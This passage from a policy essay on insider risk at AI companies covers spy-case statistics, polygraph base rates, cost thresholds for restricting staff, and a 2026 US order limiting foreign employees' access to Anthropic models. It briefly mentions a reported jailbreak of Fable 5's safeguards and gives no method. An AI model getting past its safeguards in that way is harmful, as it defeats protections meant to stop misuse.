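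Martin and Sarah Mercer conclude from case histories in *I'm Sorry Dave* that most known insiders turn after they join, though they don't give a percentage. They consider deliberate infiltration less common, but it does happen. Herbig describes the case of Marta Velazquez, whom Cuba recruited in 1983 while she was a graduate student, years before she began advising American government agencies as a lawyer. She then recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, who later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading official on Cuba. Their training in Cuba included practice polygraph tests. Better initial screening might have caught either woman, but it could not have caught Bishop, who had not yet met the student in that case.

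The ages in the study also suggest that people change. Of the 67 offenders who began in 1990 or later, 34 were at least 40 at the time, and none was under 20. A check on a recruit of 25 may be of little use in judging the same person two decades later.

The motives are more varied than the emphasis on debt might suggest. Money was a motive for 28% of the post-1990 group and divided loyalties for 22%, and 68% received no payment. Sixty per cent volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter, and family or friends recruited the rest. An investigator who looked only for debt and foreign handlers would miss many of these people.

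None of these figures gives the probability that a person with a particular trait will become a spy. To estimate that, Herbig would need a comparison group of loyal employees with the same access. Men made up 91% of the post-1990 offenders, for example, but she points out that men also hold far more of the jobs with access to secrets. The study includes only known cases, and spies who escape detection may be more careful, less indebted or better trained than those who are caught. Most of the information comes from published sources, which leave gaps, and the education of 27 of the 67 recent offenders is unknown. Herbig acknowledges that 209 cases over nearly seventy years are too few for more than simple counts. Most of the cases involve government secrets, and nobody knows how closely a thief of model weights would resemble a Cold War spy.

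Wilder (2017) argues in *Why Spy Now?*, an article in the CIA's journal, that people spy when a vulnerable personality, a personal crisis and an opportunity come together. The personality traits are psychopathy, narcissism, immaturity and grandiosity. Wilder concedes that many people, perhaps most, have some of these traits and never do anything wrong. The crisis may be obvious to colleagues, such as a looming bankruptcy, or hidden, such as silent anger over a slight. A hostile intelligence service may also create the crisis, for instance by running up a target's gambling debts.

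This account fits many cases in hindsight, but it would be hard to use in advance, because a manager who looked for grandiosity at an AI company would find it in many people. Martin writes that some official-looking lists of warning signs rest on "little more than guesswork", and he and Mercer say that practitioners are still struggling to find valid predictors of insider risk in people. That is a good reason to ask Nadia about her debt rather than treat it as a forecast of what she will do.

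### What a government sees and what an employer sees

A government can see much more of a person's private life than an employer can. It can require full and truthful answers, and a refusal to give them normally ends the application. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Policy Guidance* includes directives on what cleared people must report about themselves, the use of public social media posts, and polygraph tests, whose accuracy is disputed. An adjudicator may also have secret counterintelligence information. If Nadia's old client worked for a foreign spy service, the government might know this even if her employer did not.

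An ordinary AI company has none of these powers, and employment and privacy law limits what it can ask. But it can see what its staff do at work. It may find from its logs that Nadia opened a repository unrelated to her project or copied an unusual amount of data late at night. Her colleagues may notice that she has become withdrawn, or that a new friend is very curious about her job. Martin thinks that colleagues and managers are often the best, and sometimes the only, people to detect insider risk. They need to know what to report and to trust the person they report it to.

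A company rarely keeps this evidence in one place. Human resources may know about a grievance, the cybersecurity team about the downloads and the legal department about a dispute over a side job. Each item may look harmless to the people who have it. Martin proposes a working group of these departments with a clear mandate, which is cheaper than reorganising the company. But more people can then read an employee's private information, so the group needs limits on what it may collect and who may see it.

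Behaviour at work has an important advantage over private history because it can show that someone is breaking a rule now, while a debt shows only that they might be open to pressure. But the model weights may already be gone by the time an unusual download appears in the logs, so a company that relies on its logs still needs controls that slow a thief down.

### Clearing the right people, and the cost of trying

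The best argument for individual evidence is that groups contain very different people. A rule against anyone with family in a rival country would exclude Nadia, even if her brother had an ordinary job and her ties to the United States were strong. A rule based only on her post would treat her the same as a colleague in that post who had sold his last employer's source code. An adjudicator who looked at the evidence on each person could clear Nadia and refuse the colleague. Under the American guidelines, dual citizenship alone does not disqualify someone, and the person can always point to mitigating facts.

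Individual evidence can also expose people whose group membership raises no suspicion. PERSEREC's 2008 study found that 65% of American spies were born in the United States, according to Secrecy News. A company that watched only its foreign-born staff would therefore have missed most of the known spies. The figure does not show whether native-born people are safer or more dangerous than immigrants, because most cleared Americans are presumably native-born as well.

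These advantages depend on good judgement, which varies between agencies. Applicants can also get inconsistent advice before they are judged. According to Walsh and colleagues, some dual citizens received conflicting or incorrect guidance about their foreign passports. One official described the questions on the form as "clear as mud". An applicant who misunderstands a question and leaves something out may look dishonest, which under Guideline E is worse than many of the things applicants have to disclose.

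Delay is the easiest drawback to measure. Warner recalled that the government's backlog had reached 725,000 cases, and that a top-secret clearance took more than two years. By 2023 the backlog had been below 200,000 for some time, and Miller said that processing times had fallen by more than 40% since early 2020. The Performance Accountability Council's 2026 averages are under three months, even for high-risk investigations. That is much shorter than two years, but still long for an AI company that wants a researcher to start next week, particularly if a competitor will hire her without asking about her family.

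The process also makes honest people uncomfortable, which can make the evidence less reliable. Some applicants arrive for an interview without knowing its purpose, and some have asked to bring a lawyer because they thought they were criminal suspects. In earlier research that Walsh and colleagues draw on, dual and naturalised citizens felt that investigators did not consider them "American enough". Interviewers can also mistake the manner of some autistic applicants for deception. People who distrust the process, or fear that an employer will see their answers, may hold back facts about their health, debts or past drug use. The adjudicator then has less information, and the omissions make those applicants look worse.

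Walsh and colleagues base their findings on four interviews with government experts, three industry listening sessions, a review of websites and previous RAND research. They did not interview a new sample of applicants, so they cannot say how common these experiences are. Their practical suggestions, such as plainer questions and regular updates on progress, still seem worth adopting, and an AI company could do both at little expense.

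The Security Executive Agent maintains that "no amount of oversight or security procedures" can replace personal integrity. This may be true of secrets a person remembers, but it is less convincing for model weights, which a company can store so that no one person can copy them alone. Adjudicators also get little feedback that would help them judge integrity better. They find out about some of the spies they cleared, often decades later, but almost never learn what the people they refused would have done with access.

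## The arithmetic of wrong refusals and missed insiders

Before a company runs a check, it can estimate how many honest people the check will flag and how many insiders it will miss. The estimate depends on the share of insiders the check would catch, the share of honest staff it would wrongly flag, and, most of all, the base rate, which is the share of staff who are insiders.

### Why most flags are false

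Suppose an AI company has 3,000 staff, three of whom would steal or misuse a model if they could. Its check catches 80% of these insiders and wrongly flags 5% of honest staff. On average, it flags 2.4 of the three insiders and about 150 of the 2,997 honest staff. A flagged person therefore has about a 1.6% chance of being an insider (2.4 out of about 152).

This is easy to get wrong because 80% is the chance that the check flags an insider, while the company wants the chance that a flagged person is an insider. Bayes' theorem connects the two. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of insiders the check catches and *f* the share of honest people it flags, then:

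P(insider, given a flag) = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With *b* at 0.001, *s* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.05, the answer is 0.0008 / 0.05075, which is again about 1.6%.

The flag is still useful because it raises the probability that someone is an insider almost sixteenfold, from 0.1% to about 1.6%, while passing the check lowers it to about 0.02%. But a flagged person is still far more likely to be honest than to be an insider. For a flag to be right half the time, the check could wrongly flag only two or three of the 2,997 honest staff. It is hard to imagine any check that looks at debts, relatives abroad or unusual working hours doing this, because so many honest people have them.

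The company could instead check only the 100 people who can read the model weights. False flags would fall to about five, few enough to investigate properly. But if insiders are no more common in those jobs than elsewhere, a flagged person still has a 1.6% chance of being an insider. If one of the three insiders worked among those 100 people, the base rate there would be 1%, and that chance would rise to about 14%. Insiders are probably somewhat more common in such jobs, since recruiters have more reason to approach people who can copy the weights, but how much more common is a guess.

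### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The polygraph is a well-studied test for screening individuals. It records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner uses them to judge whether the person is lying. US law generally stops private employers from screening applicants this way, so few AI companies will use one, but the same arithmetic applies to any test of similar accuracy.

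The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, commissioned the National Research Council's review of polygraph science, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The review panel imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, taking a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is roughly the chance that the test would rate a random liar as more deceptive than a random honest person, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The assumed accuracy was generous, since the panel reported a median of 0.86 in the laboratory data and expected real screening to do worse.

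An agency that uses the test must decide how strong a reaction counts as a failure. The panel calculated the results for a strict threshold and a lenient one.

| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Honest staff who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Honest staff who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

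With the suspicious threshold, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies. With the friendly one, it has to investigate only 41, but eight of the spies keep their access and now have a test result in their favour. The panel found this choice unacceptable and the test too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees.

These figures illustrate the problem and do not measure any real workforce. The panel warned readers not to take the exact numbers literally, because they depend on a simplified model of how the test behaves. It was more confident that the base rate affects the results far more than the test's accuracy or the choice of threshold. The National Research Council calculated that if half of the 10,000 people were guilty, as might happen among criminal suspects, at least 83% of those who failed the same test would be guilty. A polygraph that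 helps detectives may therefore be nearly useless for finding a spy among loyal staff.

Researchers still disagree about how accurate the polygraph is. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed fifteen years of research in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* and found that its quality had changed little and that the panel's main conclusions still stood. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) reached a more favourable view from 138 datasets in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*. They found that accuracy rose when people had more at stake, which counts against the claim that laboratory studies overstate the test's accuracy. The panel had argued that field studies overstate it too, because investigators often lack independent proof of who was lying. Handler works for Converus, which sells lie-detection technology.

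This disagreement hardly matters for screening. Honts and colleagues estimate that the test catches 87.9% of liars and correctly passes 84.3% of honest people. They call these pooled figures suspect, and they left out broad pre-employment screening tests. If the figures held for the panel's imaginary workforce, about nine spies and some 1,570 honest employees would fail, so a person who failed would have only about a 0.6% chance of being a spy.

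The Energy Department eventually tested far fewer people. Staff in about 20,000 positions had to take periodic polygraph tests when the department announced a plan to limit them to roughly 4,500 of the most sensitive posts, according to Government Executive's *Fewer employees at Energy Department to undergo lie-detector tests* (2003). Limiting tests by position reduces the number of false accusations, but it makes each failed test more reliable only if spies are more common in the selected posts. The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) ended general polygraph screening without specific cause. Under the new rule, one reason for a test was an unresolved foreign connection that an evaluation had already found. Testing people when there is already some evidence about them raises the base rate of spies among those tested, so a failed test is stronger evidence.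 The rule also kept some random testing, which lacks this advantage, and barred managers from punishing anyone or denying access on a test result alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* put the number of employees covered after the change at between 2,000 and 2,500.

Combining several weak tests might also help. If an employee failed two checks as accurate as the AI company's, and the checks made their mistakes independently, the chance that she was an insider would rise to about 20%. But flagging only employees who failed both would catch just 64% of insiders, and the mistakes probably would not be independent. An honest engineer with complicated finances and a brother abroad might fail both checks for the same reasons. The panel saw good theoretical grounds for combining tests but found no serious studies of it.

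### What each mistake costs

A company may reasonably accept many false flags if each one does little harm and a missed insider could do a great deal. The table lists the main harms and the few figures available.

| Mistake | Cost | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting an honest person | Delay while investigators settle the matter | Federal high-risk investigations averaged 82 days in mid-2026 |
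| | Suspicion and a stalled career | The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, with some officers in effect suspended for years (National Research Council) |
| | Skilled people who resign or never apply | Many people who commented on the Department of Energy's proposal predicted this, but nobody there counted them |
| | A replacement who has to learn the job | No dollar figure |
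| Admitting an insider | Theft, sabotage or misuse | From almost nothing to enormous (National Research Council) |
| | Losses that nobody can reverse | By 2024, one leading model had leaked irreversibly, and arguably a second (RAND) |
| | A false sense of security, if the insider passed a check | No figure |

The false sense of security may be the least obvious of these. The National Research Council found a widespread belief among officials that a person who passes a polygraph is "cleared". Under the friendly threshold, passing lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.10% to 0.08%. An AI company that let an engineer work alone when copying weights because they had passed would be giving up a useful control on the basis of almost no information.

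Wrongly turning away an applicant usually harms the employer less than wrongly sidelining an employee who has spent years learning the work. The harm to both sides is greater when the job needs rare skills. The panel compared refusing a nuclear physicist with refusing a baggage screener. Many AI researchers are closer to the physicist, because they are hard to replace and have few employers to choose from.

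Missed insiders vary even more. According to research cited by the National Research Council, 38% of the Americans caught spying since 1978 were caught on their first attempt. Many known spies were junior people who tried clumsily to sell a few secrets. But an engineer may need only one attempt to take model weights, and catching her afterwards does not bring them back.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

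Let *p* be the probability that a person would cause a particular harm, *C* the cost of restricting her if she is honest, and *L* the loss from admitting her if she is an insider. Restricting her has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because the restriction is wasted only if she is honest. Admitting her has an expected cost of *pL*. The company should restrict her when:

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

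Medical researchers developed the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease, although it has not been widely used. In the version in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), *L* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *C* is the harm of treating a healthy one. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, applies the rule to automated decisions and points out that a bank can rationally decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate. By the same reasoning, an AI company can rationally restrict an engineer who is probably honest.

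Suppose *C* is $2 million, including lost work, the cost of a replacement and the damage to the employee's own career. The next table applies the rule to four values of *L* and to three people: one the company has not checked, one the check flagged and one who passed. The values of *C* and *L* are illustrative.

| Loss (*L*) | Restrict above | Unchecked (0.1%) | Flagged (1.6%) | Passed (0.02%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
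| $20 million | 9% | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | Admit | Restrict | Admit |
| $5 billion | 0.04% | Restrict | Restrict | Admit |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

If a missed insider would cause a $1 billion loss, giving the flagged employee access has an expected cost of nearly $16 million, while restricting her costs about $2 million. If the loss would be $20 million, giving her access has an expected cost of about $315,000, so the company should not restrict her, even though the evidence about her is the same.

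The position mainly determines *L*. An engineer who can copy the weights might be able to cause the billion-dollar loss, while a product engineer who uses the model through a logged interface might be able to cause only the $20 million one. Evidence about the individual changes *p*. By grading the post first, the company can work out how much evidence it needs before restricting the person in it. The division isn't exact, because a powerful post also attracts recruiters, which raises *p*, and a person's technical skill can affect *L*.

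Above about $2 billion, the base rate alone justifies restricting everyone in the role whom the company has not checked, but people who pass a good check can still be allowed access up to about $9.5 billion. Beyond that, even a person who passes is too great a risk, while below about $125 million even a flag does not justify a restriction. In both of these cases the check would not change the company's decision, so running it only to decide whom to refuse would waste money.

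A company that restricts everyone still cannot refuse everyone, because somebody has to run the model. The first refusal might cost $2 million, but refusing the last engineer who understands the system could stop the company's work. Restrictions on the most dangerous posts therefore have to let the people in them do their jobs.

### How far to trust the rule

The formula is simple, but its inputs are mostly guesses. One might estimate the loss from stolen weights by what a thief saves by not training the model, such as $78 million for GPT-4 or nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. With *C* at $2 million, the thresholds are about 2.5% and 1%, so the flagged employee keeps her access to GPT-4 but loses it to Gemini Ultra. Neither figure measures the actual loss, which could be smaller because the developer still has its copy, or much larger if the thief used the model to attack a power grid.

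The base rate is at least as uncertain. The National Research Council mentioned one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, a rate of 0.001%, though this leaves out any who escaped detection. Sella Nevo's imaginary chief executive was 98% confident in each employee, which implies a rate of 2%. At 0.001%, a flag from the AI company's check justifies a restriction only when *L* exceeds about $12.5 billion, while at 2% the threshold is about $6 million.

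A security team should also do a separate calculation for each kind of harm, so that it multiplies each probability by the loss from that same harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors about a related mistake, counting the same outcome in both the probability and the loss. Many more employees will tell a spouse something confidential than will sell secrets to a foreign state. If the team multiplied the probability of gossip by the loss from stolen weights, it would end up restricting nearly everybody.

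For such reasons the National Research Council's panel advised against a full cost-benefit calculation for polygraph screening. It doubted that anyone could measure morale and a slightly better chance of catching a spy in the same units. The rule can still expose a hidden assumption, which colleagues can then question. If a manager wants to restrict someone with a 1% chance of being an insider, and restricting an honest person would cost $2 million, he must believe that an unrestricted insider would cause a loss of more than about $198 million.

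Insiders also adapt. A foreign service that knows the company looks for debts can recruit somebody without any, or pay off the debts of the person it wants. Trained spies may be able to control the reactions that a polygraph measures, and they have the strongest reason to try where the secrets are most valuable. If the AI company's check caught only 20% of insiders, the chance that a flagged employee was one would fall from 1.6% to 0.4%, while just as many honest people would be wrongly flagged. The company might never notice, because the check would still flag about 150 employees.

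Adaptation can also help the company, if the prospect of a check deters insiders. The panel thought polygraph testing probably had some deterrent value but was struck by how little evidence there was about it. It also thought random tests probably deterred more than predictable ones, which is partly why the Energy Department kept them. Because the rule treats *p* as fixed, it doesn't count the insiders who never apply because of the check, or the honest applicants who stay away for the same reason.

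*C* often falls on people other than those who benefit from the restriction. A refused engineer may lose a career, while the company and the public become slightly safer. If managers count only the company's own costs, they might put *C* at $200,000 instead of $2 million. The threshold for a billion-dollar loss would then fall from 0.2% to 0.02%, roughly the risk posed by someone who has passed the check. But a company may also ignore losses that fall on outsiders. If it put *C* at $2 million but expected to bear only $100 million of the billion, it would set the threshold at about 2% and admit the flagged employee. Counting everyone's costs, as the National Research Council recommends, corrects both errors. The engineer would still be uncompensated, though the company could offer her paid leave or an equally good job elsewhere. Whether the company may restrict her at all on a statistical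 judgement is a moral question that can't be settled with the formula.

### Options between refusal and trust

So far the company has had only two choices, but it can also look more closely before deciding. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes two thresholds for doctors. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, treats the patient at once above the upper one, and orders a test between them.

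The same method applies to a flagged employee. Suppose an investigation costs $200,000, mostly in work she can't do while her access is suspended. It identifies 90% of insiders and wrongly implicates 2% of honest people. With *L* at $1 billion and *C* at $2 million, the company should trust anyone whose probability of being an insider is below about 0.03%, investigate anyone between 0.03% and 1.7%, and refuse anyone above that. The flagged employee, at 1.6%, is just below the upper limit, so the company should investigate her. She returns to work if the investigation clears her, as it should for nearly all of the 150 honest people in her position.

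Such an investigation may not exist. Medical screening works partly because doctors can follow a doubtful result with a more accurate test, but the National Research Council found no equivalent for the polygraph. The council still recommended using a failed test only as a reason to investigate. A security team can verify a debt or ask why someone downloaded a file, but it has no similar way to check what caused a change in heart rate.

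A two-person rule may be cheaper still. In the earlier example, 100 people can read the weights, the expected number of insiders among them is 0.1, and the possible loss is $1 billion. Suppose requiring two people for every copy costs $100,000 per person in lost time and prevents 90% of the expected loss. The table compares the rule with the alternatives, leaving out the price of the check.

| Policy for the 100 people | Expected cost |
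|---|---|
| Trust everyone | $100 million |
| Refuse everyone | $200 million |
| Refuse only those whom the check flags | $30 million |
| Apply a two-person rule to everyone | $20 million |
| Apply a two-person rule and refuse those whom the check flags | $22 million |

The last policy costs more than the two-person rule alone. The two-person rule prevents most of the loss, reducing *L* from $1 billion to $100 million for each person and raising the threshold for refusal from 0.2% to about 2%. A flagged person's 1.6% risk is now below that threshold, so restricting the role allows the five or so honest people whom the check would have removed to keep their jobs.

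This result depends on how well the two-person rule works. If the rule prevented less than 80% of the expected loss, refusing access to the flagged employees would lead to a lower total loss than relying on the rule alone. The rule could easily prevent less than that if colleagues approved each other's requests without reading them, or if two insiders worked together. If a researcher could sell what she remembers, the company still has to refuse her access, trust her, or limit what she learns.

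## Nationality as a substitute for evidence

In June 2026 the US government barred some of Anthropic's staff from the company's newest models because they were foreign. It did not consider what their jobs let them do, or whether their conduct or ties suggested a risk. The restrictions ended within three weeks, but the government still claims the power to impose them.

### Eighteen days in June

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, Just Security, 2026) cites a report in The Information that administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. The industry objected, and the president's 2 June executive order on AI did not include the idea.

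Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. On 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the company would need what Lutnick called an "individually-validated license" to restore anyone's access. Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

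Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, known flaws. None of these accounts mentions suspicion of any Anthropic employee, but the order still applied equally to Canadian and Russian engineers. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), notes that Lutnick relied on a regulation tied to particular countries and calls its use against every foreign person worldwide unprecedented.

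Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with approved organisations and their foreign staff. The restrictions stayed in place for Fable 5, which is the same model with broader safeguards. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff therefore needed a licence to use the version built for the public but not the more dangerous one.

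On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on "deemed export", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Lutnick made no decision about other models. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

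Senator Kirsten Gillibrand later asked the administration how it would avoid cutting off foreign employees who pose no real risk, Fortune (2026) reported in August. The government's public action since then has mostly concerned hardware. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes an interim rule of 16 November meant to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published any general rule on foreign staff at AI companies by the start of December.

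### How access becomes an export

The June letter extended the deemed-export rule, which has applied to other industries for decades. The relevant country is the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A company has to answer several questions to determine whether it needs a licence.

An AI company first has to find out whether the government controls the technology. BIS publishes a list of controlled technologies. A Biden-era rule would have added some model weights to the list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something. A company therefore can't settle the question just by reading the list.

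The company then has to establish the employee's citizenship and residency status. Suppose three engineers grew up in the same Chinese city and still have parents there. Mei is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, so releasing controlled technology to her counts as an export to China. Wen is also on a work visa but became a Canadian citizen, so releasing it to him counts as an export to Canada. Jun is a Chinese citizen with American permanent residency, so he isn't a foreign person and the rule doesn't apply to him. Yet all three might be equally exposed if someone in that city wanted to pressure them through their families.

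The next question is whether the company has released anything. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving an engineer the weights probably counts as a release, but letting someone type questions to a model may not. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and under three of its advisory opinions, still on its website, remote use of cloud software is not an export. The Commerce Department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada has challenged the June letter in court, arguing in part that Lutnick exceeded his authority.

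The law is therefore clearest for the few employees who handle weights and source code, and unclear for the many who only use a model. Even if access to a model is not a release, a particular answer from it might be. For example, an evaluator who gets a model to explain how to make a controlled pathogen may receive controlled technology that nobody at the company had written down.

If exporting that technology to the employee's country would require a licence and no exception applies, the company must apply for a licence. Exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but Khawam and Schnabel point out that no comparable exception covers nationals of China. Each application concerns one employee and includes a résumé, which officials read for signs that the employee might pass the technology on. Officials can attach conditions to their approval. Until they decide, the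 company must keep the employee away from the controlled work.

Most companies with foreign staff and controlled technology manage this through a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may access what. BIS looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. At an aircraft manufacturer, information security might consist mainly of locking certain drawings in a restricted folder and logging who opens it. That would not be enough at an AI company, because an internal model can produce controlled information that was not in any folder. Khawam and Schnabel recommend logging what employees ask a model and what it answers, which would give the company a record if it needed to report a violation.

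Nationality works here as a rebuttable presumption. Mei's citizenship triggers the restriction, and evidence about her can lift it. But she has to wait while officials consider that evidence. Jun does not have to wait, although he has the same passport and his parents may live on the same street as hers.

### Contacts instead of citizenship

American rules on weapons include one test that is more individual than this and another that is harsher. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military equipment and the technical data behind it. Section 126.18 deals with foreign companies that already have permission to hold such items and employ people from third countries. Nationality alone does not bar those employees. The company can rely on a security clearance from its own government or screen them for "substantive contacts" with certain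 countries, including China.

Substantive contacts include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion. An employee with such contacts is presumed to pose a risk of diverting the technology, though the State Department can set the presumption aside. Suppose a British defence contractor employs a woman who left Shanghai as a child and knows nobody there, and an Englishman who flies to Shanghai every month for a business he runs on the side. A rule based on nationality would stop her but not him. The contacts test would rightly do the reverse, at least if he is among the employees the company screens.

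A test of contact with a country's nationals is less independent of nationality than it looks, because most people who emigrated as adults have family in the country they left. If a company counts every weekly phone call to a relative, nearly all its Chinese staff will fail, and the test will have almost the same effect as a nationality rule while requiring more paperwork. The American guidelines for classified access are better because they require reviewers to consider who the relative is and whether anyone could exploit the relationship.

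An American AI company can copy the contacts test, but section 126.18 does not exempt its own staff in the United States. ITAR requires a licence for them, and the State Department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. In practice this is close to a conclusive presumption, because Mei could show that she has no contacts in China and still be refused. The company often cannot tell beforehand whether a model's answer will fall under ITAR or the milder Commerce rules, so Khawam and Schnabel expect it may have to exclude her from work designed to draw out weapons-related answers, such as some biological and chemical evaluations.

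### The case for a nationality rule

One argument for a nationality rule is that the Chinese government has more power over Chinese engineers than over American ones, even if both are equally honest. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law (Article 7), and allows intelligence agencies to ask them for that help (Article 14). An American engineer can refuse a Chinese intelligence officer and return home safely. A Chinese engineer with parents in China can also refuse, but she may then be afraid to visit them, and the officer may put pressure on them. Even an engineer's excellent character gives a company little protection against such pressure.

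Ties abroad, such as Nadia's brother's new job in the earlier example, are also hard to check. A foreign service that knows how investigators work can give its recruit a clean history more easily than a different citizenship. A rule that requires checking only a passport is quick to apply, and nobody can talk an adjudicator out of it.

Several American officials find this persuasive. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republican senators urged the Energy Secretary to remove thousands of Chinese nationals from the department's laboratories, citing the risk to the government's AI programme (The Washington Times, 2026). The Wall Street Journal, in an October report carried by Mint, said that a number of Trump administration officials see Chinese nationals working at AI companies as a vulnerability and allege that some share secrets with Beijing. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee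 in April that Chinese AI companies owed part of their success to a state-backed campaign of theft. H. R. McMaster, a retired general and former national security adviser, told Defense One (2026) that the American response to espionage "has lagged way behind".

There is good reason to take the threat seriously, but theft by a state does not show which employees will help it. The intelligence law creates a broad duty, but its text does not show how often the authorities enforce it against engineers abroad. It also does not cover the same people that American export law restricts. Jun is still a Chinese citizen and owes the duty, but he is not a foreign person under export law. The Canadian engineer whom Lutnick's letter cut off has no such duty. The argument from compulsion supports paying attention to particular governments and anyone they can pressure, including naturalised Americans with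 relatives in those countries, but it does not support a rule against foreigners in general.

### What a passport can and cannot predict

Suppose nationality does help predict who is an insider. An AI company has 3,000 staff, of whom 600 are foreign persons. Three of the staff are insiders, and two of those three are foreign persons, so a foreign employee is eight times as likely to be an insider as an American one. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good data on the real ones.

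On these assumptions, a foreign employee has a 0.33% chance of being an insider. Excluding all 600 would remove two insiders and 598 honest people, and leave the third insider in place. The 0.33% chance is above the 0.2% threshold calculated earlier for a post whose holder could cause a $1 billion loss by copying the weights, so for such a post a nationality rule would be better than trusting everyone under the formula. For a product engineer, whose threshold was 9%, the chance would be too low to justify the rule.

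The company has options besides those two policies, and they weaken the case for a nationality rule. It could give its foreign staff the check from the earlier example. Those who passed would each have about a 0.07% chance of being an insider, well below the threshold, and about 568 honest people would keep their access. Or it could require two people for every copy of the weights, which raised the threshold to about 2% in the earlier example. The chance of being an insider would be well below that for both foreign and American staff.

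Barring Chinese citizens from the weights would also give a Chinese intelligence service more reason to approach the Americans who have access. Benjamin Bishop, the retired American officer who gave secrets to a Chinese graduate student, would have passed any nationality test. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, the OpenAI engineer in the October 2026 case, who was accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room, was a Saudi citizen with permanent residency, which also put him outside the export-law category.

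### Who would leave

A rule against foreign staff would affect much of the field. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. They also cite a finding by MacroPolo, a think tank's research programme on China, that 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China.

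Neither figure measures the share of staff a nationality rule would exclude. "Foreign-born or foreign-educated" includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad, none of whom are foreign persons under export law. Conference authors include many people who work at universities or outside the United States. The AI companies do not publish how many of their staff with sensitive access lack American citizenship or permanent residency. Still, the figures suggest that replacing all of these staff would be hard, particularly as China runs its own programmes to recruit such people.

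Some evidence on how scientists react comes from the Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in November 2018 as a campaign against economic espionage. Prosecutors extended it to academics who had failed to disclose Chinese funding or appointments. MIT Technology Review, which built a database of the cases, reported in December 2021 that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction figure needs care because many defendants were abroad, beyond the reach of American courts. But several prosecutions of academics collapsed, including the case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which the government dropped in January 2022.

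The department ended the initiative the following month. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he had not found that prejudice drove its decisions, but he accepted that it had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

Yu Xie and colleagues measured part of that effect in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between late 2021 and early 2022. Sixty-one per cent had thought about leaving the country, and 42% were afraid to conduct research. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving never go. The researchers also used the addresses on published papers to trace a rise in moves from American to Chinese institutions, although the pandemic and better jobs in China probably account for some of it.

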